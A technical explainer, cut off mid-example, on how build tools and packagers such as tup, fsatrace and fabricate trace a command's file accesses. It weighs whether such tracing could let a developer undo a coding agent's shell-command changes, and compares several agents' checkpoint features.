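# Build tools and reproducibility packagers that trace file access, and what they offer for recording a coding agent's changes

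## Why build tools record file access, and what undoing an agent's command requires

A build tool runs the compilers and other commands that turn a project's source files into a finished program. Its main benefit is that when a developer changes one file out of thousands, it reruns only the commands that depend on that file. A reproducibility packager runs a program once, collects the files the program needed, and bundles them so that the program also runs on another machine. Both kinds of tool need a record of which files a command uses, and some of them get it by monitoring the command as it runs.

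Coding agents are another reason to record file access. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running shell commands, often on a developer's own machine. If one of its commands deletes or overwrites the wrong files, the developer can restore them only if some program recorded what the command changed and kept a copy of the earlier contents.

Most of the tools that watch or confine commands are older than the problem of undoing an agent's changes. fabricate, a single-file Python build tool from the company Brush Technology, has a 2009 copyright notice and credits Bill McCloskey's earlier tool memoize for the idea. In *Build System Rules and Algorithms* (2009), Mike Shal, who wrote the build tool tup, examined where existing build tools fall short and why developers still rebuild everything from scratch. The packagers CDE and ReproZip followed in 2011 and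 2013. Google released Bazel, the public version of its internal build tool, in 2015.

### A header that the build script leaves out

Suppose a program consists of one C file, `report.c`, which takes its page width from a header called `page.h`. A header is a separate file whose text the compiler inserts wherever the C file has a matching `#include` line. The developer builds the program with make, the classic Unix build tool, and writes this rule:

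```
report: report.c
	cc -o report report.c
```

The first line declares that the program `report` depends on `report.c`, and the second gives the command that produces `report`. When the developer types `make`, the tool compares the two files' modification times and runs the command only if `report.c` is newer than `report`.

Now the developer changes the width in `page.h` from 80 to 100 and types `make` again. The timestamp of `report.c` has not changed, so make reports that everything is up to date, and the program still prints 80 columns, with no error message. The fix is to add `page.h` to the first line of the rule. This attaches the header to the output, even though the source file includes it, because a header change makes the compiled file out of date but not the source file, as Peter Miller explains in *Recursive Make Considered Harmful*.

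A wrong page width is a mild case. In a larger program, two files can be compiled with different memory layouts for the same data structure, and the program crashes for no reason visible in the source. Parallel builds can also fail, because the tool may start two jobs at once if it has no record that one reads a file the other generates. Developers who suspect any of these problems usually delete all outputs and rebuild from scratch, which works but can take a very long time.

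Developers often forget to declare dependencies, even in well-maintained projects. In *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules*, Licker and Rice changed the input files of open-source projects one at a time, ran an incremental build after each change, and compared the files it updated with those it should have updated. They found missing or redundant dependencies in 30 projects, including the Linux kernel, MySQL and Redis. In one example, a rule generates a header by running a Python script on a template. The rule lists the template as a dependency but omits the script, so an incremental build doesn't regenerate the header when someone fixes the script.

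Compilers can help a little. The C compiler gcc has an `-MMD` option that lists the headers it used in a format make can read. Shal (2014), in *Clobber Builds Part 2*, points to two gaps. The first is that gcc doesn't report failed searches. If it looks for `page.h` in the directory `local` and then finds it in `shared`, it lists only `shared/page.h`. If somebody later creates `local/page.h`, a build from scratch uses the new file, but an incremental build does nothing because no file on its list has changed. The second gap is that only gcc has the option. A build also runs Python scripts, shell scripts and programs it has compiled, and somebody would have to add the same feature to each of them.

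Shal's alternative is to record file access once, in the build tool, for every program it runs. His example comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. One developer there had lost time to test failures that went away after a full rebuild, and another had traced them to a header missing from the build rule for a script. Shal ran the script under tup without listing any dependencies. Tup detected the missing header and a second one, which developers had introduced a month earlier and which became the subject of a new bug report.

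### Watching the command

Some build tools go further and drop the declarations altogether. *Forward Build Systems, Formally* (2022) describes a forward build system as a simple command interpreter. The user writes the commands in order, as in a shell script, and the tool runs each one and records the files it read or wrote. With fabricate, the rule for the example is just the command `cc -o report report.c`. On the first run, the tool records that the command opened `page.h`, and it runs the command again when that file changes. Because the script lists no dependencies to fall back on, the tool has to find all of them to be safe, as *LaForge* (2021) observes.

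Watching can work at all because an ordinary program has no private route to the disk. It has to ask the operating system kernel, and each such request, for instance to open, rename or delete a file, is a *system call*. Shal follows one request on its way. The program calls a function in the C library, the standard set of routines that most Unix programs share. The library turns this into a system call. The kernel works out which file system holds the file and hands the request on. A tool can watch at any of the three links:

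```
program
   |    <-- a preloaded library
C library
   |    <-- ptrace
kernel
   |    <-- a file system served through FUSE
file system
```

A *preloaded library* is code that the system loads into a program ahead of the C library, so that it can intercept the program's library calls. *ptrace* is the Linux facility that lets one process stop another at each system call and inspect or alter the call. *FUSE* lets an ordinary program serve a file system, so that file operations pass through that program. Each technique has its own *blind spot*, a kind of file access or change that it does not record. A preloaded library, for example, does not record file accesses by a program that contains its own copy of the C library.

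A command also usually runs as more than one process. The `cc` in the example is typically a small driver program that starts the compiler proper, an assembler and a linker, and the compiler proper opens `page.h`. A *process tree* is a command together with every process that it or its descendants start. A tool that traced only the first process would miss the header, the one file the developer needed it to find.

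### Rebuilding, packaging and undoing

This watching produces an *access record*, the list of files that a command read or wrote, as reported by the tool. How good the list has to be, and in which respects, depends on what the tool uses it for.

For a build tool, the reads matter most. If an input is missing from the record, changing it won't trigger a rebuild and the program will be stale, whereas an extra input causes only a needless rerun. The tool also needs the outputs' names to detect when one is missing, but it has little reason to keep old versions because it can run the command again. The build tool fabricate detects changes to inputs and outputs by comparing MD5 sums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. These fingerprints can't be used to restore an earlier version. Its cleaning function, `autoclean`, deletes the outputs that fabricate has found, which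 is safe only if nobody wrote them by hand.

Build tools can also tolerate a failed run and use what they recorded in the next one. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes Fac, a build tool that takes a list of commands with optional inputs and outputs. If too few inputs and outputs are listed to determine a working order, the build fails, but Fac records the real dependencies as the commands run, and the build usually succeeds after a few attempts.

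A packager needs every file the program will need on the other machine, including libraries and data files the user has never heard of. A single missing file can stop the program from running there. Unlike a build tool, a packager has to copy the contents of files as well as their names, but it mainly copies files the program read. An extra file only makes the package larger.

Undoing a command requires a *change record*, a list of everything the command created, altered, renamed or deleted, with enough data to reverse it. For a new file, the record needs only its name, since reversal means deleting it. For an altered or deleted file, the record must hold the *prior contents*, what the file held before the command ran. Renaming can also destroy data. For example, `mv draft.txt notes.txt` silently overwrites any existing `notes.txt`, so the record must hold that file's contents too. Reads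 hardly matter for undo. A careful build tool has to remember the failed search for `local/page.h`, but that search changed nothing on the disk.

An access record can therefore contain everything a build needs and still not help someone get a file back. Licker and Rice built a tracer on ptrace that detects deletions and renames as well as reads and writes. When a process deletes a file, the tracer marks the path as deleted. This is all a dependency graph needs, but it isn't enough to restore the file.

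Timing makes undoing a command harder. In the common mistake `sort names.txt > names.txt`, the shell empties `names.txt` before `sort` reads it. A tool that examines a log afterwards will find an accurate record that the command wrote `names.txt`, but the names will already be gone from the file. To save them, a tool has to act before the system call that empties the file takes effect, or have an earlier copy.

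*Forward Build Systems, Formally* points out that a build which writes to its own inputs cannot run correctly from a memory of past commands alone, because the past state is ambiguous. In a build, this is a fault in the script, but coding agents do it routinely. Their task is to change source files, and a command such as `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, reads and overwrites the same path. A second attempt, which Fac can make, also won't help with undo if the record omits a hand-written file that the command overwrote, because no rerun will regenerate it.

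### What coding agents' own checkpoints cover

Several coding agents already offer undo, under names such as checkpoint, rewind or rollback. Whether it covers changes made by a shell command depends on how the product tracks changes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, backs up a file just before one of its own editing tools modifies it. Shell commands bypass those tools, and Anthropic states in its September 2026 documentation that rewinding cannot undo their changes to files. In its November 2026 documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic adds that a rewind does not reverse a change made by `sed -i` or another command unless an editing tool had modified the same file in the main conversation. In that case, restoring the backup removes the command's change along with the tool's. If the command ran first, though, the backup presumably already contains its change. Rewinding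 also skips symbolic links and hard links (extra names for a file stored elsewhere), as well as most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code assigns parts of a task.

Microsoft's editor VS Code has the same gap. According to the November 2026 version of Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor's list of pending agent edits, called the working set, includes changes made with supported editing tools but not those made by terminal commands and scripts. The editor also takes a snapshot of affected workspace files before each request, but restoring one does not reverse completed terminal commands. For those, Microsoft refers users to the version control system Git, which can restore what the developer had committed or staged but has no copy of a new file the developer had never added.

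OpenCode, an open-source agent, avoids the question of which tool made the change. It takes a snapshot of the working directory before each step of the model and another when the step ends, and it attributes to the step whatever differs between them. A file that a shell command rewrote thus counts like any other. OpenCode's *Snapshots*, in a version of October 2026, lists what remains outside:

- files that Git has instructions to ignore
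- untracked files larger than 2 MiB
- anything outside the session's active directory
- Git's own data, databases and running processes

Excluding ignored files makes sense for a build tool, since most of them are compiler output that a developer can regenerate. But developers also tell Git to ignore files containing passwords and local settings, so that no copy ends up in the project's history. If an agent's command deletes one of those files, neither OpenCode nor Git can restore it. Cline, another agent, commits the project's files to a separate, hidden Git repository after every tool use, including commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* (copy of May 2026) says this captures files that Git does not track, but warns that it may use significant storage and slow the agent down in very large projects.

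Comparing two snapshots of a directory shows what changed but not who changed it. In June 2026, GitHub described a rewind feature for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, that restored the entire workspace to an earlier snapshot. This reversed the effects of shell commands, but it also reversed the user's own edits and deleted every file created after the snapshot. By September, GitHub was describing a design that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. The new page still includes the old warning that rewinding reverts everything, including shell changes, so it is unclear from the page whether a file rewritten by a shell command counts as one Copilot changed.

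Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, can save a file's contents before a shell command changes it and still not restore them on rollback. Its checkpoints are off by default. When they are on, the agent takes a snapshot before its file tools run and before any shell command on a fixed list of destructive ones, such as `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and redirection of output into a file. A Python script that deletes files is not on the list. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, in a version of November 2026, the ordinary rollback restores only files whose current contents match what the agent's file tools last wrote, and treats the rest as the user's own work. It therefore treats a file that `sed -i` has just changed as a hand edit and skips it, even though the snapshot holds the earlier contents. The user can ask for a full restore, but that also overwrites real hand edits. Hermes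 lacks a record of which files the command's process tree changed.

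## Intercepting library calls with a preloaded library

A preloaded library can follow a command through much of its process tree without administrator rights or changes to the kernel. Most Linux programs contain only a reference to `open()`, the C library function that opens a file, and not its code. Before the program's own code runs, the dynamic linker connects the reference to a library that has a function of that name. As code.kummerlaender.eu's *notes on function interposition in cpp* (2016) explains, users can configure the linker through the `LD_PRELOAD` environment variable. The linker loads any library listed there before the others, so that library's functions override later ones with the same name.

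A tracer can therefore supply its own `open()`, usually called a wrapper. With the command `cc -o report report.c` from the earlier example, this works as follows:

1. The tracer sets `LD_PRELOAD` to the path of its library and starts `cc`.
2. The linker loads the tracer's library and then the C library. When it looks for `open`, it finds the wrapper first.
3. When the process calls `open()`, the wrapper runs. It asks the linker for the next function of that name, which is the real one, and calls it.
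4. The real function makes the system call. If the call succeeds, the wrapper adds the path to a log.
5. The wrapper returns the result, and the program carries on as usual.
6. Any process that `cc` starts normally inherits its environment variables, including `LD_PRELOAD`, so the linker loads the library there too. One of these processes is the compiler proper, which opens `page.h`.

The wrapper must not change how the program behaves. Its own work can overwrite `errno`, the variable programs read to learn why a call failed. Milicevic (2020), in *Eagerly load syscall symbols of importance*, changed the Linux wrappers of BuildXL, Microsoft's build engine, to save `errno` after the real call and restore it before returning. The same change made the wrappers report an access only after the real call, which helps avoid deadlocks when several libraries intercept the same functions. Reporting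 after the call suits a build tool, but it is too late to save a file's old contents for undo, because the real `open()` may already have emptied the file.

### Tup's first tracer

The first version of tup, from early 2008, used this method. Shal described the work in a development journal, now available as Debian's *journal.html* in the archive of that Linux distribution. In an early test, Shal compiled a file `main.c` that includes a header `lib.h`, and the preloaded library printed three lines (the notes on the right are added here):

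```
tup: Access file 'main.c' mode 0 from func open       <-- read
tup: Access file 'lib.h' mode 0 from func open        <-- read
tup: Access file 'main.o' mode 1 from func fopen64    <-- write
```

The header is in the log although nobody had declared it. The library ignored files in `/tmp` and files that did not exist.

Each of the compiler's processes loads its own copy of the library, so neither copy had the full list of file accesses. One process had read `main.c` and `lib.h`, and another had written `main.o`. The copies also could not reliably save their lists on exit, because a process can replace itself with another program without running the library's closing code. Shal therefore wrote a launcher that starts a small server, sets `LD_PRELOAD`, runs gcc and gathers the reports from every copy through a socket.

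The archiving program `ar` writes its output under a temporary name and then renames it, for example to `lib.a`. Shal's server handled such renames by replacing the temporary name with the final one throughout its list, as if `ar` had written `lib.a` directly. This gives a clean dependency graph, but the list no longer shows the rename that would have replaced an older `lib.a`, which is where an undo tool would need to save a copy.

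Shal measured the overhead on 100 C files that each included seven headers. The build took about 10% longer than plain make when all the files were in one directory, and 29% longer when they were in directories seven levels deep. Much of the extra time in the second case was spent creating nested directories for the dependency records. With flat storage, the builds took 12% and 14% longer.

### fsatrace

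fsatrace is a small standalone tracer that uses the same technique. The build systems Shake and Rattle use it, and Google maintains its own version to build the Fuchsia operating system. According to Fuchsia's *fsatrace*, some of those builds have more than 200,000 actions, hundreds of which can run at once.

The user chooses which operations to log by giving a string of letters, and Fuchsia's *Filesystem Access Tracer* lists the choices:

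| Letter | Operation |
|---|---|
| `r` | opening a file to read it |
| `w` | opening a file to write it |
| `m` | moving or renaming a file |
| `d` | deleting a file |
| `q` | querying a file's metadata, such as its size |
| `t` | changing a file's timestamps |

Each line of output has a letter followed by a path. (The documentation swaps the descriptions of `r` and `w` in its section on output, but the code uses them as above.) For a move, the destination comes first. In a directory `/home/ana`, the command `mv draft.txt notes.txt` should thus produce:

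```
m|/home/ana/notes.txt|/home/ana/draft.txt
```

This line is the same whether or not the command overwrote an existing `notes.txt`. In the source code of Fuchsia's version, the letter `w` covers any call to `open()` that could create, empty, extend or otherwise write to a file. The log therefore doesn't show whether undo should delete the file or restore it.

The wrappers log only calls that succeed, so the failed search for `local/page.h` is missing here too. The code also has no wrappers for `mkdir()`, `link()`, `symlink()`, `chmod()` or `truncate()`, which matters more for undo. If a command uses `chmod` to make a script non-executable, the log won't show the change.

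A preloaded library gets control before the real call, so it can do more than log names. *change*, a small tool from tree.kummerlaender.eu, reports changes instead of reads. Typing `change` in front of a command produces a summary of renames and removals, with a diff for each edited file. Kummerlaender (2016) reports in *src/utility/logger.h* having first assumed that `open()` had no side effects, then discovering that Emacs uses it to empty a file before writing the new text. The library now checks for the flag that empties a file and, if it is set, starts tracking the file before passing the call on.

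Even so, `change` doesn't save enough for undo. In the source code at code.kummerlaender.eu, the wrapper for deletion logs the file's name but keeps no copy. The wrapper for renaming tracks the file being moved but not the one it replaces. Both would be fairly easy to fix by copying the file before it is deleted or replaced, but calls that never reach a wrapper are a harder problem.

### Calls that the wrapper misses

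A statically linked program contains its own copy of the C library, so the linker has no `open` to look up and the wrapper never runs. Go programs on Linux also bypass the wrapper because they make system calls directly, without the C library, as Neil Mitchell, Shake's author, explains in a post that Hacklines republished.

This is why tup replaced the method on Linux with a file system served through FUSE. Shal considered preloading quite good overall and thought that tests and extra code could deal with its other faults. But Go binaries on Linux were static at the time, as were many core FreeBSD tools, including gcc, which a build tool needs to trace.

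Such a program also used to make fsatrace hang. The tracer creates a named pipe, a channel through which the preloaded library sends its log, and waits for the library to open the other end. If the program never loads the C library, nothing opens it. Fuchsia's *Poll the fifo once before reading*, a change from about early 2025, limits the wait to two seconds, after which fsatrace prints an error. The program is already running by then and may have changed files. The error message includes a warning that starting the program through `bash` won't help. Bash loads the C library, so the check passes, but fsatrace still can't trace the program that bash starts.

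Function names cause smaller gaps. Macros may turn a C program's call to `open()` into a reference to `open64()`, and fsatrace needs a separate wrapper for each. The names also change between versions of the C library. In October 2022, Microsoft removed functions from BuildXL that had become obsolete after version 2.33 of glibc, the usual C library on Linux. On Linux, fsatrace wraps only the older names for metadata queries, such as `__xstat`, so it presumably misses queries by programs compiled against newer versions of glibc. Operating systems can also add new calls that modify files, as chadaustin.me's *Scalable Build Systems* notes in a review of tup's preloaded tracer.

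Symbolic links can make the log wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose `latest.txt` is a link to `may.txt`. Running `rm latest.txt` deletes the link and leaves `may.txt` alone, but fsatrace follows the link before it logs the deletion, so the log lists `may.txt` as deleted. An undo tool that relied on the log would try to restore a file that still exists and would not recreate the link.

Child processes can also fail to inherit the preloaded library. The launcher in Fuchsia's version passes the library's path and the pipe's path through environment variables. Test runners and deployment scripts sometimes give their child processes a fresh environment so that results don't depend on a developer's settings, and those processes then get neither variable. For security, Linux also restricts preloading in programs such as `sudo` that run with another user's privileges.

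On macOS, the corresponding variable is `DYLD_INSERT_LIBRARIES`. Apple doesn't support static linking of the C library, and in 2014 Shal was starting to favour preloading again on macOS. But versions after OS X 10.10 have System Integrity Protection, which stops users from inserting libraries into programs that come with the system. Developers can work around this by installing their own compiler. Shake can also copy a system program to a temporary directory and run the copy, which works until the copy starts another system program. These workarounds suit an agent poorly, since the shell, `rm` and `mv` are all system programs.

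Microsoft had similar trouble with an early macOS version of BuildXL's sandbox, which used inserted libraries that missed protected processes (Microsoft, 2018). The company switched to a kernel mechanism, which added 15–40% to running time. *Remove macOS sandbox (managed) code and logic* (Lynch, 2024) later removed macOS support from BuildXL's sandbox.

### Function interception on Windows

On Windows, which has no `LD_PRELOAD`, a tracer can get a similar result by modifying functions in a program's memory. BuildXL does this with a version of Detours, Microsoft's library for intercepting functions. It starts a process suspended, attaches its own code to the Windows functions that handle files, and lets the process run. The code reports reads, writes, directory listings and checks for a file's existence, and it can block access to a path. Microsoft says this adds 1–5% to the running time.

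Child processes complicate this method on Windows, which runs both 32-bit and 64-bit programs. BuildXL keeps tracing when a program of one kind starts a program of the other, but the Windows version of fsatrace loses track when a 32-bit program starts a 64-bit one. Mitchell ran into this problem only once, because of a five-year-old copy of the shell `sh`.

BuildXL can save a much fuller record than fsatrace. According to BuildXL's *File Access Trace File*, every operation has a sequence number, a process, a path, the type of access requested and an error code. A separate list gives each process's parent. An undo tool could use this to work out which changes came from a particular command's process tree, which Hermes Agent cannot do. The tool would still need another source for the files' prior contents. The trace files are also large, taking up 36 GB in a test build with 440,000 steps, or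 about 80 KB per step.

MSBuild, the build tool behind Visual Studio, has a simpler tracker called `Tracker.exe`. One test listed in *135 references to FileTrackerTestHelper* uses it to run the search program `findstr` on `test.in`, then checks that the file's full path appears in the log `findstr.read.1.tlog`. MSBuild uses such logs to decide what to rebuild. An example in Microsoft's *msbuild logs* shows it recompiling `Project1.cpp` because the header `Project1.h` had changed. Make failed to do this for `page.h`.

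### Use in an agent's shell

Preloading adds little enough delay to be practical for an agent. Zhuang (2022), in *Use fifo for IPC instead of shm*, timed a loop that ran `touch` 5,000 times. The median was about 8.7 seconds without fsatrace and 10.8 seconds with it, or roughly 0.4 milliseconds more per command. Since `touch` does almost nothing except start up and update a timestamp, longer commands would usually slow down by a smaller percentage.

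This method usually fails without warning. A build runs the same few compilers every day, so a developer can check once that the tracer records them, and can rebuild from scratch if it doesn't. An agent may run any program on the machine, including one it has just downloaded or compiled. If it formats a project's Go source files in place with `gofmt -w`, the log on Linux would normally show the shell starting and nothing from `gofmt`. The log would look the same if `gofmt` had found nothing to change. The developer would discover the gap only when trying to recover an old version.

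The two-second check in fsatrace doesn't help here, because agents normally pass their commands to a shell, and the shell loads the C library. Since July 2024, BuildXL on Linux has treated a mismatch in the number of messages from its sandbox as an error. This can reveal a lost report, but not a program that runs without the wrapper, because that program sends no reports.

A recorder could detect many of these gaps. The shell starts other programs through the C library, so a wrapper could log each start. Each copy of fsatrace's library already logs the program it has loaded into. If the shell started `gofmt` but no report came from `gofmt`, the recorder could mark its list of changes as possibly incomplete. It could then compare the directory with a snapshot, if it had taken one before the command ran. Shal considered using ptrace for statically linked programs and a preloaded library for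 the rest, but this would have meant building and maintaining two tracers.

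## Reading a system-call log: fabricate

A preloaded library misses the files `gofmt -w` changes because Go programs on Linux make system calls directly instead of through the C library. A tool that watches system calls can still record which files changed. The build tool fabricate does this with strace, a standard Linux program that logs the system calls a command makes. When the command finishes, fabricate reads the log and sorts the files into inputs and outputs.

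### How strace follows a command

strace uses ptrace. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)*, the watching process (the tracer) can have the kernel stop the watched one (the tracee) twice for each system call:

1. The tracee makes a call, for example to open a file, and the kernel stops it before carrying out the call.
2. The tracer reads the call's arguments, which include the file's path and flags for reading or writing.
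3. The tracer resumes the tracee, and the kernel carries out the call.
4. The kernel stops the tracee again, and the tracer reads the result.
5. The tracer resumes the tracee, which runs until its next system call.

The kernel can also attach the tracer to every new process that a tracee starts, an option strace turns on with `-f`. This doesn't depend on environment variables, so strace still traces a test runner's children when the runner gives them a fresh environment.

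The first stop is valuable for undo. Even if the call is about to empty a file, the file still has its old contents at that point, and a tracer could copy them before resuming the tracee. strace does not do this. It prints a line for each call, such as this one:

```
501 openat(AT_FDCWD, "page.h", O_RDONLY) = 3
```

Process 501 opened `page.h` for reading. `AT_FDCWD` means a relative path starts from the process's current working directory, and 3 is the number the process will use for the open file. A result of -1 would mean the call had failed.

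### From the log to a list of files

Suppose a developer has a script, `publish.sh`, that changes to the directory `docs` and copies `intro.txt` over an existing file in `public`. The developer runs it through fabricate, and strace produces this log (shortened here):

```
501 execve("./publish.sh", ["./publish.sh"], ...) = 0
501 chdir("docs") = 0
501 clone( <unfinished ...>
502 execve("/usr/bin/cp", ["cp", "intro.txt", "../public/intro.txt"], ...) = 0
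501 <... clone resumed> ...) = 502
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "intro.txt", O_RDONLY) = 3
502 openat(AT_FDCWD, "../public/intro.txt", O_WRONLY|O_TRUNC) = 4
502 exit_group(0) = ?
501 exit_group(0) = ?
```

The two `openat` lines aren't enough to locate the files, because their paths are relative to a directory that another process set. *Using strace to obtain build dependencies*, a 2015 post by the developer of the build tool Waf, works through a similar log in which a shell script changes its working directory to `/etc` and starts `cp`. Anyone who reads such a log has to track each process's working directory separately.

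According to its source code, fabricate 1.29.3 reads the first line of the example and creates an entry for process 501, with the project directory as its working directory. The `chdir` line changes the working directory to `docs`. The `clone` line, which records the start of a new process, is incomplete because a line from process 502 arrived before the call returned. fabricate stores the first half and joins it to the second half when that appears. Until then, it cannot determine which directory process 502 started in, so it sets that process's line aside. The completed `clone` line shows that 501 started 502, so 502 begins in `docs`, and fabricate then goes back to the line it had set aside.

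It can now resolve both paths. The first file is `docs/intro.txt`, which is an input because `cp` opened it only for reading. The second is `public/intro.txt`, which is an output because `cp` opened it for writing. At the end, fabricate merges the lists from all processes, computes an MD5 sum for each file, and stores the result under the command line in a file called `.deps`:

```
"./publish.sh": {
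    "docs/intro.txt":   "input-...",
    "public/intro.txt": "output-...",
    "publish.sh":       "input-..."
}
```

The next time the build script asks for `./publish.sh`, fabricate computes the sums again and skips the command if they all match.

The log can show whether a command created a file or overwrote an existing one, while fabricate records both simply as outputs. Here `cp` opens `public/intro.txt` with `O_TRUNC`, which empties the file, and without `O_CREAT`, so the call can succeed only if the file already exists. `cp` therefore destroyed the file's old contents. In Waf's example, `cp` opens its destination with `O_CREAT|O_EXCL`, which fails if the file exists, so the file must have been new. An undo tool could use these flags to decide whether to restore a file or delete it.

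The record also doesn't preserve the order of operations, and a second run of the same command replaces the first run's entry. Neither matters to a build, but order can matter when undoing changes. If a script swaps two files with three renames, using a temporary name, the log lists each rename in order with the old and new names, so an undo tool could reverse them one by one. The record lists the two files as outputs but doesn't show that they were swapped. Users can keep the raw logs with the `-k` option, but these don't include the files' old contents.

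### The sixteen calls

Linux has hundreds of system calls, so fabricate configures strace to log only those on a fixed list. It first checks that the installed strace accepts each name, because the available calls differ between processor types.

| System calls | What fabricate takes from them |
|---|---|
| `open`, `openat` | an input, or an output if the program opens the file for writing |
| `creat` | an output |
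| `stat`, `stat64`, `lstat`, `lstat64` | an input, since the program looked up the file's metadata |
| `execve` | an input, namely the program file |
| `mkdir` | an output, if the call succeeds |
| `rename` | the new name, as an output |
| `symlink` | the new link, as an output |
| `chdir` | the process's working directory |
| `clone`, `fork`, `vfork` | a new process and its starting directory |
| `exit_group` | the exit status |

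The list does not include `write`. A program has to open a file for writing before it can write to it, so the earlier call already identifies the file.

Other omissions do matter for undo. No call on the list deletes a file, so the log doesn't record the deletion when a command runs `rm notes.txt`. The list also lacks the calls that create hard links, change permissions, or shorten a file by its path. A user might want to undo any of these changes, but a build tool rarely needs to track them to decide whether an output is current.

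For a rename, fabricate keeps only the destination. With `mv draft.txt notes.txt`, it would at best record `notes.txt` as an output. It would not record that `draft.txt` disappeared or whether `notes.txt` already existed.

Most of the patterns also match failed calls. If a program tries to open an existing file for writing and the kernel refuses, fabricate still lists the file as an output. A failed `chdir` changes the working directory in fabricate's table but not in the process, so fabricate may resolve later relative paths to the wrong files.

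The pattern for `openat` has a related fault. A program can open a directory and pass its file descriptor to `openat` in place of `AT_FDCWD`. A relative path then starts from that directory, as the Linux manual's *open(2)* explains. fabricate ignores this argument and always starts from the working directory. If a program writes to `intro.txt` inside `docs` this way, and the project's top directory has its own `intro.txt`, fabricate lists the wrong one as the output. strace's `-y` option prints the directory's path next to its file descriptor, but fabricate doesn't use it.

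### Newer system calls

A fixed list of system calls also goes out of date, even if nobody changes the build tool. The kernel's developers keep the old calls working but add new variants, and the C library and common utilities gradually switch to the new ones.

Since glibc 2.26, released in 2017, the C function `open()` has made the system call `openat` instead of `open`. fabricate 1.29.3 traces both calls, but version 1.13 traces only `open`, so on a system with glibc 2.26 or later it would miss nearly every file that an ordinary program opens. Debian distributes a copy of version 1.13, *fabricate.py*, with the source code of the game Bos Wars, including in its 2023 release, bookworm.

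This can break a build without any warning. If a command succeeds but fabricate finds no files in the log, it stores an empty record. On the next run it has no files to check, so it finds no changes and skips the command. With version 1.13 and a recent glibc, the rule `cc -o report report.c` could run once and then never again, even if the developer changed `report.c`. Make, by contrast, detects changes to the files listed in its rules.

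The current version has the same problem with `mv`. Eggert's patch to the GNU core utilities, *mv* (2018), made `mv` first try the system call `renameat2`, with a flag that makes the call fail if the destination exists. If the call succeeds, `mv` skips most of its older code. According to a message at Sourceware (2018), this is intended, and other GNU programs are similar. fabricate doesn't trace `renameat2`, so when `mv` moves a file to an unused name, the log doesn't include the rename. If the destination exists, `renameat2` fails and `mv` continues with its other code, so whether fabricate records the overwrite depends on which call that code uses.

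For `rm`, the choice of call makes no difference. The old `unlink` and the newer `unlinkat` are both missing from the list.

A new way to start processes would leave a larger gap in the record. If a program starts a child through `clone3`, which is not on the list, strace may still log the child's file accesses, but fabricate never gets the line that connects the child to its parent. It holds back everything the child does until that line appears, so none of it enters the record.

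`openat2` is a smaller risk for now. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* notes that glibc has no wrapper function for it, so programmers have to invoke the system call directly.

Tools that intercept library calls also become outdated as new calls appear. loqs (2020), in *[fakechroot] backport statx support now used by glibc*, reported a bug in which the interception tool fakechroot failed one of its own tests because glibc had started using `statx`, a newer call for looking up metadata, which fakechroot did not support.

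strace offers a partial remedy. With `-e trace=%file`, it logs every call that takes a file name, and the Linux manual's *strace(1)* recommends this so that users don't forget a call such as `newfstatat`. The strace developers then maintain the list. fabricate would still need a pattern for each new call, because it has to know which argument is the destination. `%file` also leaves out calls that refer to a file by number, such as `fchmod`, which changes the permissions of an open file.

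Someone has to write those patterns, and according to its README, fabricate needs a new maintainer. The version on the Python Package Index, 1.29.0, is older than the one in the repository.

### Files that fabricate leaves out

Before adding a file to the record, fabricate applies three more tests:

- The file must still exist when fabricate reads the log, which is after the command has finished.
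- It must be inside one of the chosen directories. By default, this is only the project directory.
- It must not be inside a directory whose name begins with a dot, such as `.git`.

These are reasonable filters for a build. A compiler creates and deletes temporary files, and rerunning it because one is gone would be pointless. Few projects need to rebuild when a system library or Git's internal data changes. The first test also removes failed searches, so fabricate omits them, as gcc's list of headers does.

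The filters remove some of the changes that users would most want to undo. If a command empties `notes.txt` and then deletes it, the log shows the first step, but fabricate drops the file because it no longer exists. The filters also drop edits that agents make outside the project, such as to `.bashrc` in the home directory, and inside dot directories, such as to the automation scripts that GitHub reads from `.github`. A dot at the start of a file's own name doesn't matter, so fabricate does record a change to `.env` in the project directory.

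fabricate can also miss files whose names contain quotation marks. strace puts a backslash before each quotation mark, but fabricate's pattern ends the name at the first one. For a file called `"hi".txt`, the pattern doesn't match and fabricate ignores the line. Waf's author reported this to the project in 2015 and published a pattern that works, but version 1.29.3 still has the old pattern.

fabricate probably also misses files whose names contain accented or non-Latin letters. By default, strace replaces each byte of such a letter with a backslash and a number, according to the Linux manual. fabricate doesn't convert these back, so it looks for a file whose name contains the literal backslashes and digits, doesn't find one, and treats the file as no longer existing. It would therefore not record an agent's rewrite of `résumé.txt`.

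Finally, fabricate discards the whole record if the command ends with an error, unless the build script sets it to ignore the exit status. That suits a build tool, which will run the command again anyway. But with an agent, a failed command is often the one the user wants to undo, such as a migration script that rewrote half the files in a directory and then crashed.

### When strace is not available

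Where strace isn't available, as on Windows, fabricate can compare files' timestamps instead. Before running a command, it records when each file in the chosen directories was last read and last modified, and it checks again afterwards. It treats new files and files with a newer modification time as outputs, and files with only a newer access time as inputs.

The old FAT file system records access times only to the day, so before running the command, fabricate moves recent timestamps back by a day so that it can detect any new access. Afterwards, it restores the timestamps of files the command didn't use.

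Timestamps are weaker evidence than a log. Like snapshots, they don't show which program changed a file, which may be why fabricate allows parallel builds only with strace. The comparison again misses deleted files, because it only covers files that exist afterwards. It also misses an overwrite if `mv` replaces `notes.txt` with an older draft, because the modification time moves backwards and the code only checks for times that have moved forwards.

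In version 1.29.3, this fallback probably never runs. fabricate first tests whether the file system updates access times for a file and for a directory. To read the directory, it calls Python's `os.walk`, which reads nothing until a program iterates over its results, and fabricate never does. The directory's access time therefore stays the same, and fabricate treats the file system as unsupported. The code that compares access times also calls a function that Python removed in version 3.7.

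The last resort is to run every command every time and record nothing. This is slow but safe for a build, since no output can be out of date. If a tool for recording an agent's changes did the same, the user would have no undo and might not find out until they needed it.

### What autoclean deletes

fabricate does have one function that reverses something. `autoclean` goes through `.deps`, deletes every file listed as an output, and then deletes `.deps` itself. In an ordinary build, this returns the project to its state before the first run, because the commands created all those files.

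If a command changed an existing file, `autoclean` deletes that file as well. Suppose an agent adds a line to a hand-written settings file:

```
echo "width = 100" >> settings.ini
```

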